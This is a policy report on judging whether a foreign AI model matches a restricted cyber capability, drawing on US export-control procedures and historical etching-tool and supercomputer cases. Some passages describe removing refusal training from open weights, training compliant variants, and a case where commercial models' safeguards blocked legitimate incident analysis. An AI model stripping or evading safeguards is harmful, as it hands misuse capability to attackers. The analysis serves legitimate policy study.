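# Judging whether a foreign AI model matches a restricted capability

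## Why a match abroad matters and what has to be compared

Governments and AI companies sometimes limit who may use an AI model because of something it can do, such as finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The ability that prompts the limit is the restricted capability, and the model under the limit is the restricted model. The limit can be an export control, which bars a company from supplying foreign users, or a developer's own decision to keep a model in-house or offer it only to vetted customers. If someone objects that a foreign model can already do the same thing, an official or a company has to decide whether that is true and, if so, whether the restriction still makes sense.

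The objection that a restricted item is available elsewhere is older than AI. In US export control, "foreign availability" means that buyers can get an equal item from a source outside the United States. An item legally counts as equal if it is of comparable quality, or if it is similar in the characteristics that matter to the control. The same dispute now arises over AI models. When a US government order of June 2026 forced the developer Anthropic to shut off its model Claude Fable 5, the company replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that, among other things, the ability at issue was "widely available from other models".

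An open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model, such as Claude Fable 5, is available only through its developer's service, or not at all. Its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and ban users who abuse it. Most of these safeguards stop working once a model's weights are public, and people who have a copy can often undo the refusal training too.

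### The argument for loosening

People who argue for lifting a restriction say that it is useful only to the extent that it keeps a capability from certain people or delays them in getting it. They argue that those people can already get an equal substitute, so the restriction does neither and still burdens the side that imposes it.

Restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026. Its staff first gave the attack records to leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the investigation with GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines.

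Commey also expresses the reasoning about denial as a simple mathematical model, in which an actor finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance that the actor still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If the restricted model is worth q to that actor, releasing it after t years adds, on average, q × e^(−λt) to what the actor would have had anyway. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it after one year adds about 39 percent of q for the adversaries and about 50 percent for the defenders, so the restriction was holding the defenders back more.

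A third group, opportunistic attackers, would use a powerful model if it were easy to get but would not search for one. Their λ is near zero, so release gives them almost the whole of q. Commey considers a hostile state that already has a substitute. The control then has no effect on that state, but it can still be worth keeping if the misuse by others and the lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders lose. The control therefore "denies nothing" only if everyone it is meant to stop can get the substitute, which is a much stronger claim than that some foreign laboratory has caught up.

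Companies use the same argument about their own products. Thinking Machines, an American developer, published the weights of its Inkling models partly because people could already download equal or stronger ones. This is a claim about marginal risk, the AI policy term for the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. But the company's paper, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". The company also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

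Test scores are the usual evidence in these disputes, but they only help establish whether the foreign model equals the restricted capability, and only on the tasks tested. They don't show who can get the foreign model or what harm the control does at home.

### What a test score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 problems that programmers reported and fixed in public software projects. The model gets the problem report and the code from before the fix. It then writes a change to the code, which counts as correct if the changed program passes tests the model has not seen.

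OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. One reason was contamination, meaning that test questions or close copies of them were in a model's training data. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task's text and the programmers' fix. A contaminated score partly measures memory, so it can overstate how well the model would handle an unfamiliar problem. OpenAI found signs of contamination in every model it probed, including its own. Contamination distorts a comparison when one model has seen more of the test than the other. The standard remedy is a held-out benchmark, which its owners keep private.

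Benchmarks can also understate ability. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had often failed and found that 59.4 percent had serious flaws, many of them tests that rejected correct solutions. It recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but after a later audit estimated that about 30 percent of that benchmark's tasks were also broken. A task that no honest solution can pass gives a strong model no advantage over a weak one, so the two look closer in ability than they are.

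The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, also affects scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro with one scaffold and 55.4 percent with another. Six leading models tested with the same scaffold were only 4.9 points apart. Adding one search tool reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5, a Chinese model. So two developers' published scores may differ, or agree, because of their scaffolds. Testing both models with the same scaffold helps, but that scaffold may suit one of them better, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using several.

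Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompting, tools, a larger computing budget or further training. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, uses a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what a determined user could draw out. This gap can differ between the two models being compared. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones do, so a small budget can hide a newer model's lead even when both models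 get the same budget.

### Five questions in one claim

The claim "China already has this" combines at least five questions, and answering yes to one does not settle any of the others.

Whether a foreign model matches a restricted one can depend on the task. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with several Claude models. On short tests of single hacking skills, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.5. On the simulated network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a less capable model. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer tests of that kind. Still, two officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one worries about help with individual exploits and the other about attacks that run without a human.

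A claim that a foreign model matches a restricted one has to specify which version of the restricted model it means. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. As Anthropic described them at their launch, Mythos 5 went to a small group of security organizations with its cyber safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 went to the public and passed most cybersecurity requests to an older model. A foreign model could therefore beat Fable 5 at hacking and still be far weaker than Mythos 5. The right comparison is Mythos 5 if the concern is that someone will bypass the safeguards or steal the weights, and Fable 5 if the question is what an ordinary customer gets from the product.

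The foreign model also has versions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai co-wrote, says evaluators should judge open weights by what a well-resourced actor could extract from them through further training. Thinking Machines tested Inkling on that principle, using variants it had trained to comply with harmful requests.

The comparison has to specify who can use the model. A state may already have strong closed models of its own, while smaller groups depend on what they can download, as an article in Just Security points out. Tse and colleagues divide the possible users of open weights into four types: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of an AI developer. One type can also give another access, as when a professional team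 removes a model's safeguards and posts the result for ordinary users to download.

The comparison has to cover how much a user can run the foreign model and at what cost. Open weights are free to copy, but running them costs money. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI accelerator chips to run it, and Commey observes that for anyone without such equipment, a "downloadable" model is still far from "usable". A foreign model can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger model. Whether the extra attempts make up for the weaker model's lower capability depends on the task, since repetition helps little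 with a step that the model can never manage.

*How long does the answer hold?* Evaluators often express the difference between models as a capability lag, the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a later one that performs equally well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the lag of open-weight models at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, so a correct finding that no match exists can go out of date within months. A correct finding that a match exists can also go out of date. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, an opinion article by Jamison (2026), cites reports that China is considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models. Weights already downloaded would stay in circulation, but a model that foreigners can use only through a Chinese company's service could become unavailable. Commey proposes that every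 release decision state in advance what would reopen it, such as new foreign weights or a large fall in running costs.

### False matches and false gaps

An evaluator can declare a foreign model equal to the restricted one when it is weaker (a false match), or weaker when it is equal (a false gap). Contamination of the foreign model's score and a computing budget too small to reveal the restricted model's lead both tend to produce a false match. Poor elicitation of the foreign model tends to produce a false gap. AISI acknowledges that its tests probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its setup to them.

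A false match leads officials to lift a restriction that still has an effect. People who had no equal substitute gain the capability, while the officials believe that nothing has been added. Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose a developer releases a model slightly stronger than the best one available, arguing that the two are about equal. The next developer compares its own model with that one and reasons the same way. Each step looks harmless, but after several the public has a capability that nobody would have released all at once. Evaluators can limit this drift by setting a non-inferiority margin before testing, which is the largest shortfall at which the foreign model still counts as a match.

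Wrongly concluding that no foreign model matches a restricted capability keeps a useless restriction in place. The developer loses customers, and defenders go without a tool that attackers have. Buyers abroad may settle on the foreign alternative. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) argues that the alternative only has to be useful and available to win them, not better than the American product. AISI treats the capability lag as time for defenders to repair their systems before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards, so defenders who believe in a lag that does not exist will start repairs too late.

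The two errors differ most in how easily they can be reversed. If a developer publishes a model's weights because of a false match, nobody can recall the copies when a better test reveals the mistake. After a false gap, the model stays restricted, and the official can lift the restriction as soon as new evidence comes in, although some customers will have moved elsewhere and some attacks will have succeeded in the meantime. Lifting an export control on a closed model is partly reversible. The government can impose the control again and the developer can close accounts, but users keep whatever they made or learned while they had access.

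This difference affects how much proof a claim of equality needs. Let p be the probability that the match is real, M the loss from acting on a false match and G the loss from acting on a false gap. Lifting the restriction has an expected loss of (1 − p) × M, and keeping it has an expected loss of p × G, so lifting is the better choice only when p is greater than M/(M + G). If the two losses are equal, the match only has to be more likely than not. If the loss from a false match is nine times as large, which is more plausible when the decision is to publish weights, the official should be more than 90 percent sure that the match is real.

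## Plasma etching tools, 2014–2015: a formal finding that China had an equal product

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department formally found that China had its own equivalent of a controlled American machine that etches patterns into computer chips. The department used a legal procedure with four defined criteria, and that procedure still exists.

The machines do anisotropic plasma dry etching, which uses an electrically charged gas, called a plasma, to remove the parts of a silicon wafer that a protective mask leaves bare. "Anisotropic" means that the plasma cuts mainly straight down, leaving narrow trenches with upright walls. Chipmakers use the process to make ordinary processors and flash memory, as well as chips for radars and satellite links. Because of the military uses, American companies needed a license to sell the machines to China.

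### How a claim proceeds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, handles claims of foreign availability. Its rules, Part 768 of the export regulations (*Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*), apply only to controls imposed for national security reasons.

Any company or trade association can file a claim at any time. An exporter whose license BIS has refused can also file one within 90 days, to get that sale approved. Technical Advisory Committees, which advise the government on controls in their fields, can certify that a "controlled country" has a foreign source. Part 768 lists these countries, including China and Russia. The Secretary of Commerce can also open a case without a claim.

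A claim must identify the claimant and describe the foreign product. BIS also wants as much of the following as the claimant can supply:

- the product's name and model, its maker and the maker's location
- the performance characteristics on which to compare it with the American item
- production and sales figures
- how far it depends on US technology or on US-controlled parts
- the likely demand for it and the economic cost of the control
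- the reason for thinking that the country in question can get it

BIS first decides whether the claim has enough evidence to justify an assessment. If so, it announces the assessment in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and asks the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies for what they know. It also looks for evidence from industry, foreign governments, trade fairs and classified databases. BIS then makes a recommendation to the Secretary, who decides. For a claim from outside the government, the Secretary has four months from the start of the assessment to decide and five months to publish the result. There is a 90-day deadline for a committee's certification and no deadline for a case the Secretary opened.

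After a positive finding, the Secretary lifts the national security control or approves the refused license, unless the President steps in. If the United States maintains the control jointly with other countries, BIS drafts a proposal to lift it and the State Department presents the proposal to those countries. Approval of a refused license covers only the items, quantities and countries in the application. The Secretary must still refuse a sale that would by itself make the control ineffective, so exporters cannot undo the control through a series of small approvals. A claimant can appeal a negative finding, and BIS can revisit any finding when new evidence appears.

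The President can keep a control despite a positive finding by deciding that lifting it would harm national security. This override lasts six months, during which the government must negotiate with the source country to end the foreign supply. The President can extend it by up to 12 months, for a total of at most 18 months, after certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. If the foreign supply still exists when the talks end, BIS has to lift the control.

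### Whether the procedure still has force

Part 768 cites the Export Administration Act of 1979 as its authority, and Congress repealed most of that Act in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The procedure survived because, under the U.S. Code's *Transition provisions*, regulations made under the old Act stay in effect until the government changes or revokes them. The 2018 Act also requires the Secretary, in the section after the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, to establish a process for assessing whether a foreign item is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantities to make a control ineffective. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited that requirement in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), when it sought approval in May 2026 to keep collecting claims.

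But the law behind the procedure has weakened. Under the 1979 Act, as formerly codified in the U.S. Code, the President "shall not impose" controls on goods that were freely available abroad unless there was evidence that going without the controls would be harmful. The 2018 provision requires only an assessment process, "including a mechanism to address that disparity", and does not require that mechanism to lift controls. The duty to lift a control after a positive finding now appears to rest mainly on Part 768, which BIS could rewrite.

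### The four criteria and the evidence for them

BIS can recommend a positive finding only if the evidence meets all four criteria. The eCFR's *Introduction*, the government's online text of the opening section of Part 768, defines them as follows:

- Available-in-fact: the country produces the item or can obtain it from a third country. For countries outside the controlled list, an item ordinarily does not count if buyers can get it only under a license from a government that cooperates with US export controls.
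- Non-US source: the supplier is "a person located outside the jurisdiction of the United States".
- Sufficient quantity: the amount that would make the US control "ineffective in achieving its purpose". For a controlled country, this is the quantity that "meets the military needs of that country", so that American exports would not contribute significantly to its military potential.
- Comparable quality: the item "possesses the characteristics specified in the Commerce Control List", the US list of controlled goods, and is "alike in key characteristics". These include what the item does, the technology it relies on, how well it performs, how long it lasts and how easily users can maintain it. They also include "any other attribute relevant to the purpose" of the control.

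The definition of comparable quality has no numerical margin, so officials have to judge how large a shortfall still counts as "alike". The last attribute gives them some guidance by tying the comparison to the reason for the control. If the concern is that an army will make a few thousand radar chips, a foreign machine that works slowly and needs frequent repair could be close enough, even though no commercial factory would choose it.

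The eCFR's *Contents of foreign availability submissions and Technical Advisory Committee certifications* lists five kinds of supporting evidence, along with "other credible evidence". Some kinds could prove much more than others.

| Evidence | What it could prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogs and brochures | A company offers the product for sale, perhaps in a particular country | Whether the product performs as advertised, or whether anyone has bought it |
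| Operation and maintenance manuals | How the product works and what upkeep it needs | Its measured performance, since the manual is the maker's own account |
| Trade and technical articles | Sales, customers and sometimes an independent comparison | Nearly everything, if the writer only repeated a company's claims |
| Photographs | The product exists, or has reached a certain site | How well it works and how many there are |
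| Eyewitness depositions | A particular machine was running at a particular place, with the results the witness saw | Whether it runs that well every day, and how many others exist |

A supplement to Part 768 adds some stronger kinds of evidence. For quality, a claimant can submit a sample of the foreign product, an independent laboratory's comparison, or a comparison of goods made with the two tools. For quantity, BIS accepts evidence of serial production, inventories or spare factory capacity. BIS says it normally needs several types of evidence for each criterion.

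### The claim about Chinese etching tools

The claimant was Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International (SEMI), a trade association of companies that supply chip factories. SEMI had an obvious interest in the outcome. It filed on July 16, 2014, after years of discussions with the government, according to Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling*. SEMI had found a company making such tools in China and gave BIS a detailed analysis. In Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI wins request for etch equipment export control review*, SEMI's head of advocacy, Jonathan Davis, called decontrol "a necessary recognition of modern commercial realities".

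The machines fell under entry 3B001.c of the Commerce Control List. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), the entry covered tools that met two conditions. The tool had to be designed or optimized to produce critical dimensions (the widths of the smallest features the chipmaker has to control) of 65 nanometers or less. Its results also had to vary by no more than 10 percent across a wafer, excluding the outermost 2 millimeters. The 10 percent limit applies to three standard deviations, so nearly all measurements would fall within it.

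BIS opened the assessment on September 8, 2014, and gave the public 15 days to comment. It asked for the names of comparable Chinese models and their makers, production and export figures, and any tests of Chinese tools that Americans had imported. It also asked what the control was costing US companies.

The outcome appeared in the Federal Register (2015) on February 9, five months later. BIS had met with other agencies and heard from exporters. In China, its staff had visited a producer whose equipment met the 3B001.c parameters and a foundry (a factory that makes chips to order) that was using a Chinese etching tool. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security concluded that the claim met all four criteria and that keeping the control "would be ineffective in achieving its purpose".

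China was both the destination and the source, so a working Chinese producer was enough to meet two of the criteria, that the tools were available there and that they came from outside the United States. Quality and quantity required more evidence. The visit to the foundry was much better evidence of quality than a brochure, because a chipmaker loses money on every wafer that a bad tool ruins. But the notice does not name the producer or the foundry, and it includes no measurements, production figures or reliability data. Outsiders can see what kinds of evidence BIS had, but they cannot check whether one producer's output would have met China's military needs.

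Entry 3B001.c also set a minimum level of performance but no maximum, so a Chinese tool that just reached 65 nanometers would meet it, and so would an American tool several generations better. The requirement that the two be "alike in key characteristics" should guard against treating them as equals. But the finding applied to the whole entry, and the notice contains no comparison of the best Chinese tool with the best American one. If the American tools were far ahead, the finding was correct for tools at the threshold but wrongly treated the more advanced American tools as matched.

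In May 2015, in response to the finding, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) partly relaxed the control by making the tools, and the software and technology for developing and producing them, eligible for License Exception CIV. The exception let exporters ship to civilian users for civilian purposes without applying for a license each time. Sales to military users still needed a license. Removing the control entirely was up to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that agrees on a common list of sensitive goods, and BIS sent the State Department a proposal to do that.

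### Why controls came back

In October 2022 BIS issued a broad rule on advanced chips and the equipment for making them, which includes etching tools. It amended the rule in October 2023. It is unclear whether these controls work. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senators Request GAO Report on Effectiveness of Export Controls on Semiconductors*, Senators Maggie Hassan and Mitt Romney asked Congress's audit agency, the GAO, to study their effectiveness.

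The 2015 finding could still have been right even though controls later returned. BIS had asked whether China could get tools that met a 65-nanometer threshold. The later rule concerned advanced chips, and a tool that passed in 2015 might be useless for making them. But the return of controls suggests that the finding was useful only for a short time. Officials who read it as "China can make its own etching tools" would have gone well beyond the evidence, which didn't cover the next generation of machines.

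### A rarely used procedure

The etching case was the first assessment of its kind in more than 20 years. Assessments were more common in the 1980s, but few led to decontrol. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988) counted 35 that Commerce had begun by July 1987, of which it had completed nine. Two led to decontrol, for automatic wafer saws and a type of infrared laser detector. In three others Commerce decided that the existing rules did not require a license, and in four it found no foreign availability.

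The completed cases took 16 months on average, against a standard of 90 days, and one unfinished case had been open for almost four years. Commerce had trouble getting foreign companies' proprietary technical information. It was also reluctant to publish a finding that the Defense Department opposed, although the law required it only to consult Defense. The two departments could not agree on how to share evidence. Commerce offered to let Defense read the files at Commerce's offices, but Defense wanted copies.

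Commerce officials told the GAO that Defense often disputed drafts that found foreign availability but had never opposed a draft that found none. Defense was therefore more likely to challenge a mistaken finding of availability than a mistaken finding that there was none. It asked for a presidential override in four cases, but the President declined in three of them, which concerned jig grinders, wire bonders and 16-bit microcomputers.

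By 2002 companies had largely stopped asking for foreign availability studies. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the government had not completed one on chipmaking equipment since 1987. Industry officials said the last study had taken several years and was out of date when it appeared, and Commerce said no equipment maker had requested another. In 1998 Commerce refused the New Jersey company Emcore a license to sell a Chinese institute a machine for depositing thin layers of material. The institute later bought a similar machine from the German company Aixtron. A lost sale like this is good evidence of both the availability and the quality of the foreign product, since the buyer had wanted the American machine and accepted the other in its place.

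Officials also loosened controls without using the procedure. The GAO found that no foreign availability assessment supported the President's decision to raise the performance limit for computer exports in the early 2000s.

Commerce's paperwork suggests that it expects few claims. In 1998 the Bureau of Industry and Security, then under a different name, estimated ten respondents. The bureau's *Foreign Availability Procedures* (2020) refers to the "small number of claims received" and estimates two a year. It also estimates 105 hours of work for the claimant, 150 hours for others who supply evidence and 600 hours for the government. The 2026 notice also expects two respondents. These are workload estimates, not counts of actual claims, and they may be too high. The bureau's *Office of Technology Evaluation* page, which explains the procedure to exporters, links to only one case, the etching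 tools.

### The four criteria applied to an AI model

Part 768 covers software and technology as well as physical goods, so a claimant could in principle use it for an AI model under a national security control. It would not apply to a control imposed only for foreign policy reasons, or to a developer's own decision to withhold a model. Its criteria are still useful for organizing the question in those cases.

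Open weights are available-in-fact to anyone who can download them, and a successful download proves it. Under the legal definition, a closed model that a Chinese company has built and kept to itself is also available to China, because China produced it. That may be the right answer if the control is meant to deny the Chinese state a capability, but it is wrong if the concern is criminals or small groups, who cannot use a model that its developer has not released. To judge availability to them, the evaluator has to check who can open an account, from which countries, and with what safeguards in place.

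The source of a model is usually easy to establish, since the definition depends only on where the supplier is. But BIS also asks claimants how far a product depends on US technology, and for AI that dependence can matter more than the supplier's location. A Chinese developer may have started from an American open-weight model, trained on the outputs of an American closed one, or rented American chips. The US government might be able to slow the development of the next foreign model by cutting off some of those inputs.

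Published weights nearly settle the question of quantity, because they can be copied without the factory needed to build an etching tool. The remaining limit is chips. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for an installation of Kimi K3, so 6,400 spare accelerators would support about 100 installations, each able to serve many users. Whether that is enough depends on the purpose of the control. A military cyber unit might need only a few installations. If the purpose is to keep a capability from thousands of ordinary criminals, the evaluator also has to consider commercial hosting services, which let people use an open-weight model without owning any chips.

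Open weights would also make the presidential override nearly pointless. The President uses those 6 to 18 months to negotiate an end to the foreign supply. A foreign government can stop a factory from shipping machines, and can perhaps persuade a company not to publish its next model, but it has no practical way to recall a model that is already on thousands of computers.

Comparable quality is the hard criterion. For the etching tools, officials had two physical quantities that engineers knew how to measure. No such agreed measure exists for an ability like finding and exploiting software flaws, and scores on the available tests shift with the scaffold, the computing budget and the amount of contamination. The attributes in the definition also carry over unevenly:

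- Function is the ability to do the tasks that led to the restriction, so general knowledge or writing skill should not count.
- Technological approach matters little. Two models can have different designs and give an attacker the same help.
- Performance thresholds would be success rates on those tasks, with the tools and budget stated.
- Maintainability and service life favor open weights in one respect, because users can keep and modify them for as long as they like. But software changes, and a model that gets no updates will know less and less about the systems it is supposed to attack or defend.
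- The "other attribute" most relevant to the purpose of the control is often the safeguards. A weaker model that never refuses may be worth more to a criminal than a stronger one that does.

Evidence of quality is in some ways easier to get for AI models than for etching tools. BIS staff had to travel to China to see an etching tool at work, but an evaluator can download an open-weight model and run it next to the restricted model on the same tasks. With a closed foreign model, the evaluator is like a visitor to someone else's factory and can test only what the developer offers that day. A developer's published benchmark scores are like a manufacturer's brochure. Proof that people had used the model to find previously unknown flaws in real software would be closer to the foundry visit, though it would not show how often the model failed.

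Speed is a bigger problem for assessing AI models than it was for machinery. Five months is quick by the standards of the 1980s, but it is a large part of the open-weight models' capability lag, which is under a year. If a new foreign model came out in the fourth month, a negative finding that was correct when the assessment began could be wrong by the time it ended. BIS can reopen a finding, but Part 768 does not require it to, and nothing sets a date for another review.

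An AI control with a minimum score and no maximum would repeat the flaw in entry 3B001.c. Suppose the government restricts every model that solves more than half the tasks on a hacking test. A foreign model that solves 52 percent and an American model that solves 90 percent would both have the listed characteristic. If the government lifted the control because of that match, it would free both models. Part 768 already has a narrower procedure for exporters who have been refused a license, in which the evidence must concern the particular item the exporter wants to sell. Under that procedure, an evaluator would compare the foreign model with the 90 percent model and find that they were not equal.

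## Supercomputers and encryption in the 1990s: decisions on disputed evidence

Officials had visited a factory and seen a working Chinese machine before they made the etching finding. In the 1990s the US government loosened two much bigger controls, on supercomputers and encryption, on weaker evidence. People disagreed about whether anyone could keep American supercomputers from reaching countries such as China and Russia, and about whether foreign encryption products were as secure as their labels promised.

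### One number for every supercomputer

Governments used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and hunt submarines. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their export controls on the machines. At first they kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they switched to a single measure, the millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) that a computer's hardware could perform. Any machine rated at 195 MTOPS or more counted as a supercomputer. In early 1994 the threshold rose to 1,500.

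A licensing official could work out the rating from a machine's specifications without running a program. The main specifications were how fast its processors carried out instructions and how many bits they handled at once. But the rating was only a proxy for what officials cared about, which was whether a buyer could do particular military work. Rules that sort AI models by the computing power used to train them rely on a similar proxy.

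The limit also went out of date quickly. By 1998 an ordinary personal computer with a fast Pentium II chip had a rating of 408 MTOPS, more than twice the level that had defined a supercomputer until 1994.

### The lower bound of controllability

In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Stanford University to help them set a new limit. The study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), argued that a control on computers makes sense only if an important military task needs a powerful computer, a country of concern has the skill to carry out that task, and the computer has features that let governments control where it goes.

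The next step was to look for a range of limits that would satisfy these conditions. The bottom of the range was the lower bound of controllability, the performance of the strongest machine that the United States could not realistically keep from a buyer. This was the performance of either the strongest computer already available in the countries of concern or the strongest Western computer that was too hard to track, whichever was higher. A limit below that level would burden American companies without denying anyone computing power.

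The study looked at computers built in Russia, China and India, such as India's Param 8600 of 1992, which combined 64 commercially available processors. Western workstations had by then overtaken most, if not all, of these countries' machines, so the Western figure set the bound. The study therefore made a different claim from the one about etching tools. It argued that China could get a powerful American computer regardless of the rules, not that China could build an equal one.

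To judge which machines were too hard to track, they considered a model's size, age, price and sales figures, whether dealers sold it, and how easily its owner could make it more powerful. Silicon Graphics, an American workstation company, sold a two-processor PowerChallenge for $128,000 in 1994. The full version had 18 processors and cost $1.2 million. The owner of a small PowerChallenge could add processor boards without the company's help, so the company might know where a computer was but not how powerful it had become.

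The paper assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, when many copies were in use and a second-hand market had developed. On that assumption, it put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and projected that the bound would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. It acknowledged that some models might become uncontrollable after only one year, which would make the bound rise sooner.

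### How much power military work needed

Goodman and colleagues also had to find out which military tasks needed machines above the lower bound. They reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications, mostly through existing databases, and interviewed the people behind a small fraction of them. The researchers asked each interviewee for the least computing power the job required. Engineers were used to asking for more power, and the researchers warned that the answers could be subjective. They had only about three months for the whole study.

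The minimum computing power needed for a given task also tends to fall over time, because better software can get the same result from a weaker machine. For example, designers of the F-22 fighter used powerful computers but could have done the work on a machine less powerful than a supercomputer.

Much of the work turned out to be impossible to control. A country could design a basic nuclear weapon with computers available worldwide and do significant codebreaking on linked workstations. But some applications, including the development of underwater sound sensors and some kinds of radar imaging, needed at least around 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, including military weather forecasting, needed at least around 10,000.

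Very few applications fell between 4,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, so the government could raise the limit to 7,000 and give up little that it had not already lost. Raising it to 10,000 would also give up the sensor and radar work. Comparing limits in this way was the most useful part of the method, because it tied the limit to what an adversary would gain from a slightly better machine.

### The 1996 thresholds

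President Clinton announced a broad relaxation in October 1995, and new rules followed in January 1996. They divided the world into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | When an exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | Never, though exporters had to keep records |
| 2 | South Korea, Latin America, Southeast Asia | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and from 2,000 for buyers linked to the military or to weapons proliferation |
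| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya | Almost always, with sales virtually banned |

The 7,000 and 10,000 limits matched the two groups of applications in the Stanford study. The 2,000 limit for military buyers matched nothing in the study and was well below the level it treated as uncontrollable. A low limit can still be useful if it makes officials look more closely at a sale, but officials could not explain to the GAO how they had arrived at 2,000 or provide any documents.

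Commerce approved 395 licenses in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer in China was civilian or military, which was hard without intelligence that only the government had. By September 1997 they had shipped 77 of these computers to China and 19 to India without individual licenses. Seventeen others went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, which gave the government ten days to object.

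### The GAO's criticism and the replies

In September 1998 the GAO reported that the Stanford study had been a key element in the decision and had two serious weaknesses. One was a lack of evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. The study said that a computer becomes hard to track once enough copies are in use, but company estimates of how many that takes ranged from about 200 to several thousand. It also argued that stopping leaks would cost too much, but did not estimate the cost.

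The study's other weakness was that it mostly described American uses of the computers, although it was supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with them. The principal author told the GAO that the government lacked good enough data for such an assessment. The administration did not carry out its own threat assessment before changing the rules.

The Energy Department did not finish such a study for nuclear weapons until June 1998. It concluded that China's nuclear program had the most to gain from powerful computers, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. India and Pakistan had just tested weapons, and the test data might help them make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. A computer could therefore be too weak for the American applications in the Stanford study and still help another country's weapons program.

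The GAO also checked foreign availability in the legal sense. It found few foreign competitors, mainly three Japanese companies and one German company, and both countries had export controls similar to US controls. China's own machines reached about 2,500 MTOPS. China had announced one at 13,000, but US officials could not confirm it. Energy Department officials believed that India's best machine reached about 2,000, but India would not let them test it. The GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

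Commerce replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept and that it had based the decision on worldwide availability, rapid technical change and the limited military need for such machines. The GAO pointed out that in March 1998 Commerce had told Congress to set controls "above foreign availability". The Defense Department said it had considered the security risks and that the Stanford study was only one of many sources. The GAO reviewed the four sources officials named and found that the Stanford study was the only one they consistently cited. It also asked Commerce for the research behind its claim about limited military need but received none.

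Commerce and the GAO were partly answering different questions. The GAO showed that few foreign companies would sell a powerful computer to China, but China might still have been able to get an American one, perhaps second-hand or through a dealer in a third country. German and British officials told the GAO that they did not enforce American re-export rules for computers that had left the United States without a license. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added that the United States was helping to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts.

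Documented cases of controls failing would have been better evidence that the computers could not be controlled. The GAO asked for cases in which a country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer, and the agencies had none. But they would have had difficulty finding any, because government inspectors usually checked only that a computer was where it was supposed to be, and China had not allowed even those checks.

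The GAO's complaint about missing evidence was somewhat harsh. Goodman and colleagues had collected prices, sales channels and upgrade options for particular products, which was real evidence that the machines were hard to track. They had much less evidence that a determined buyer in China could get one at a reasonable cost. The GAO also did not show that the new limits were wrong. Its witness, Harold Johnson, explained in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999) that the agency had examined how the administration made the decision and had not tried to work out the right levels.

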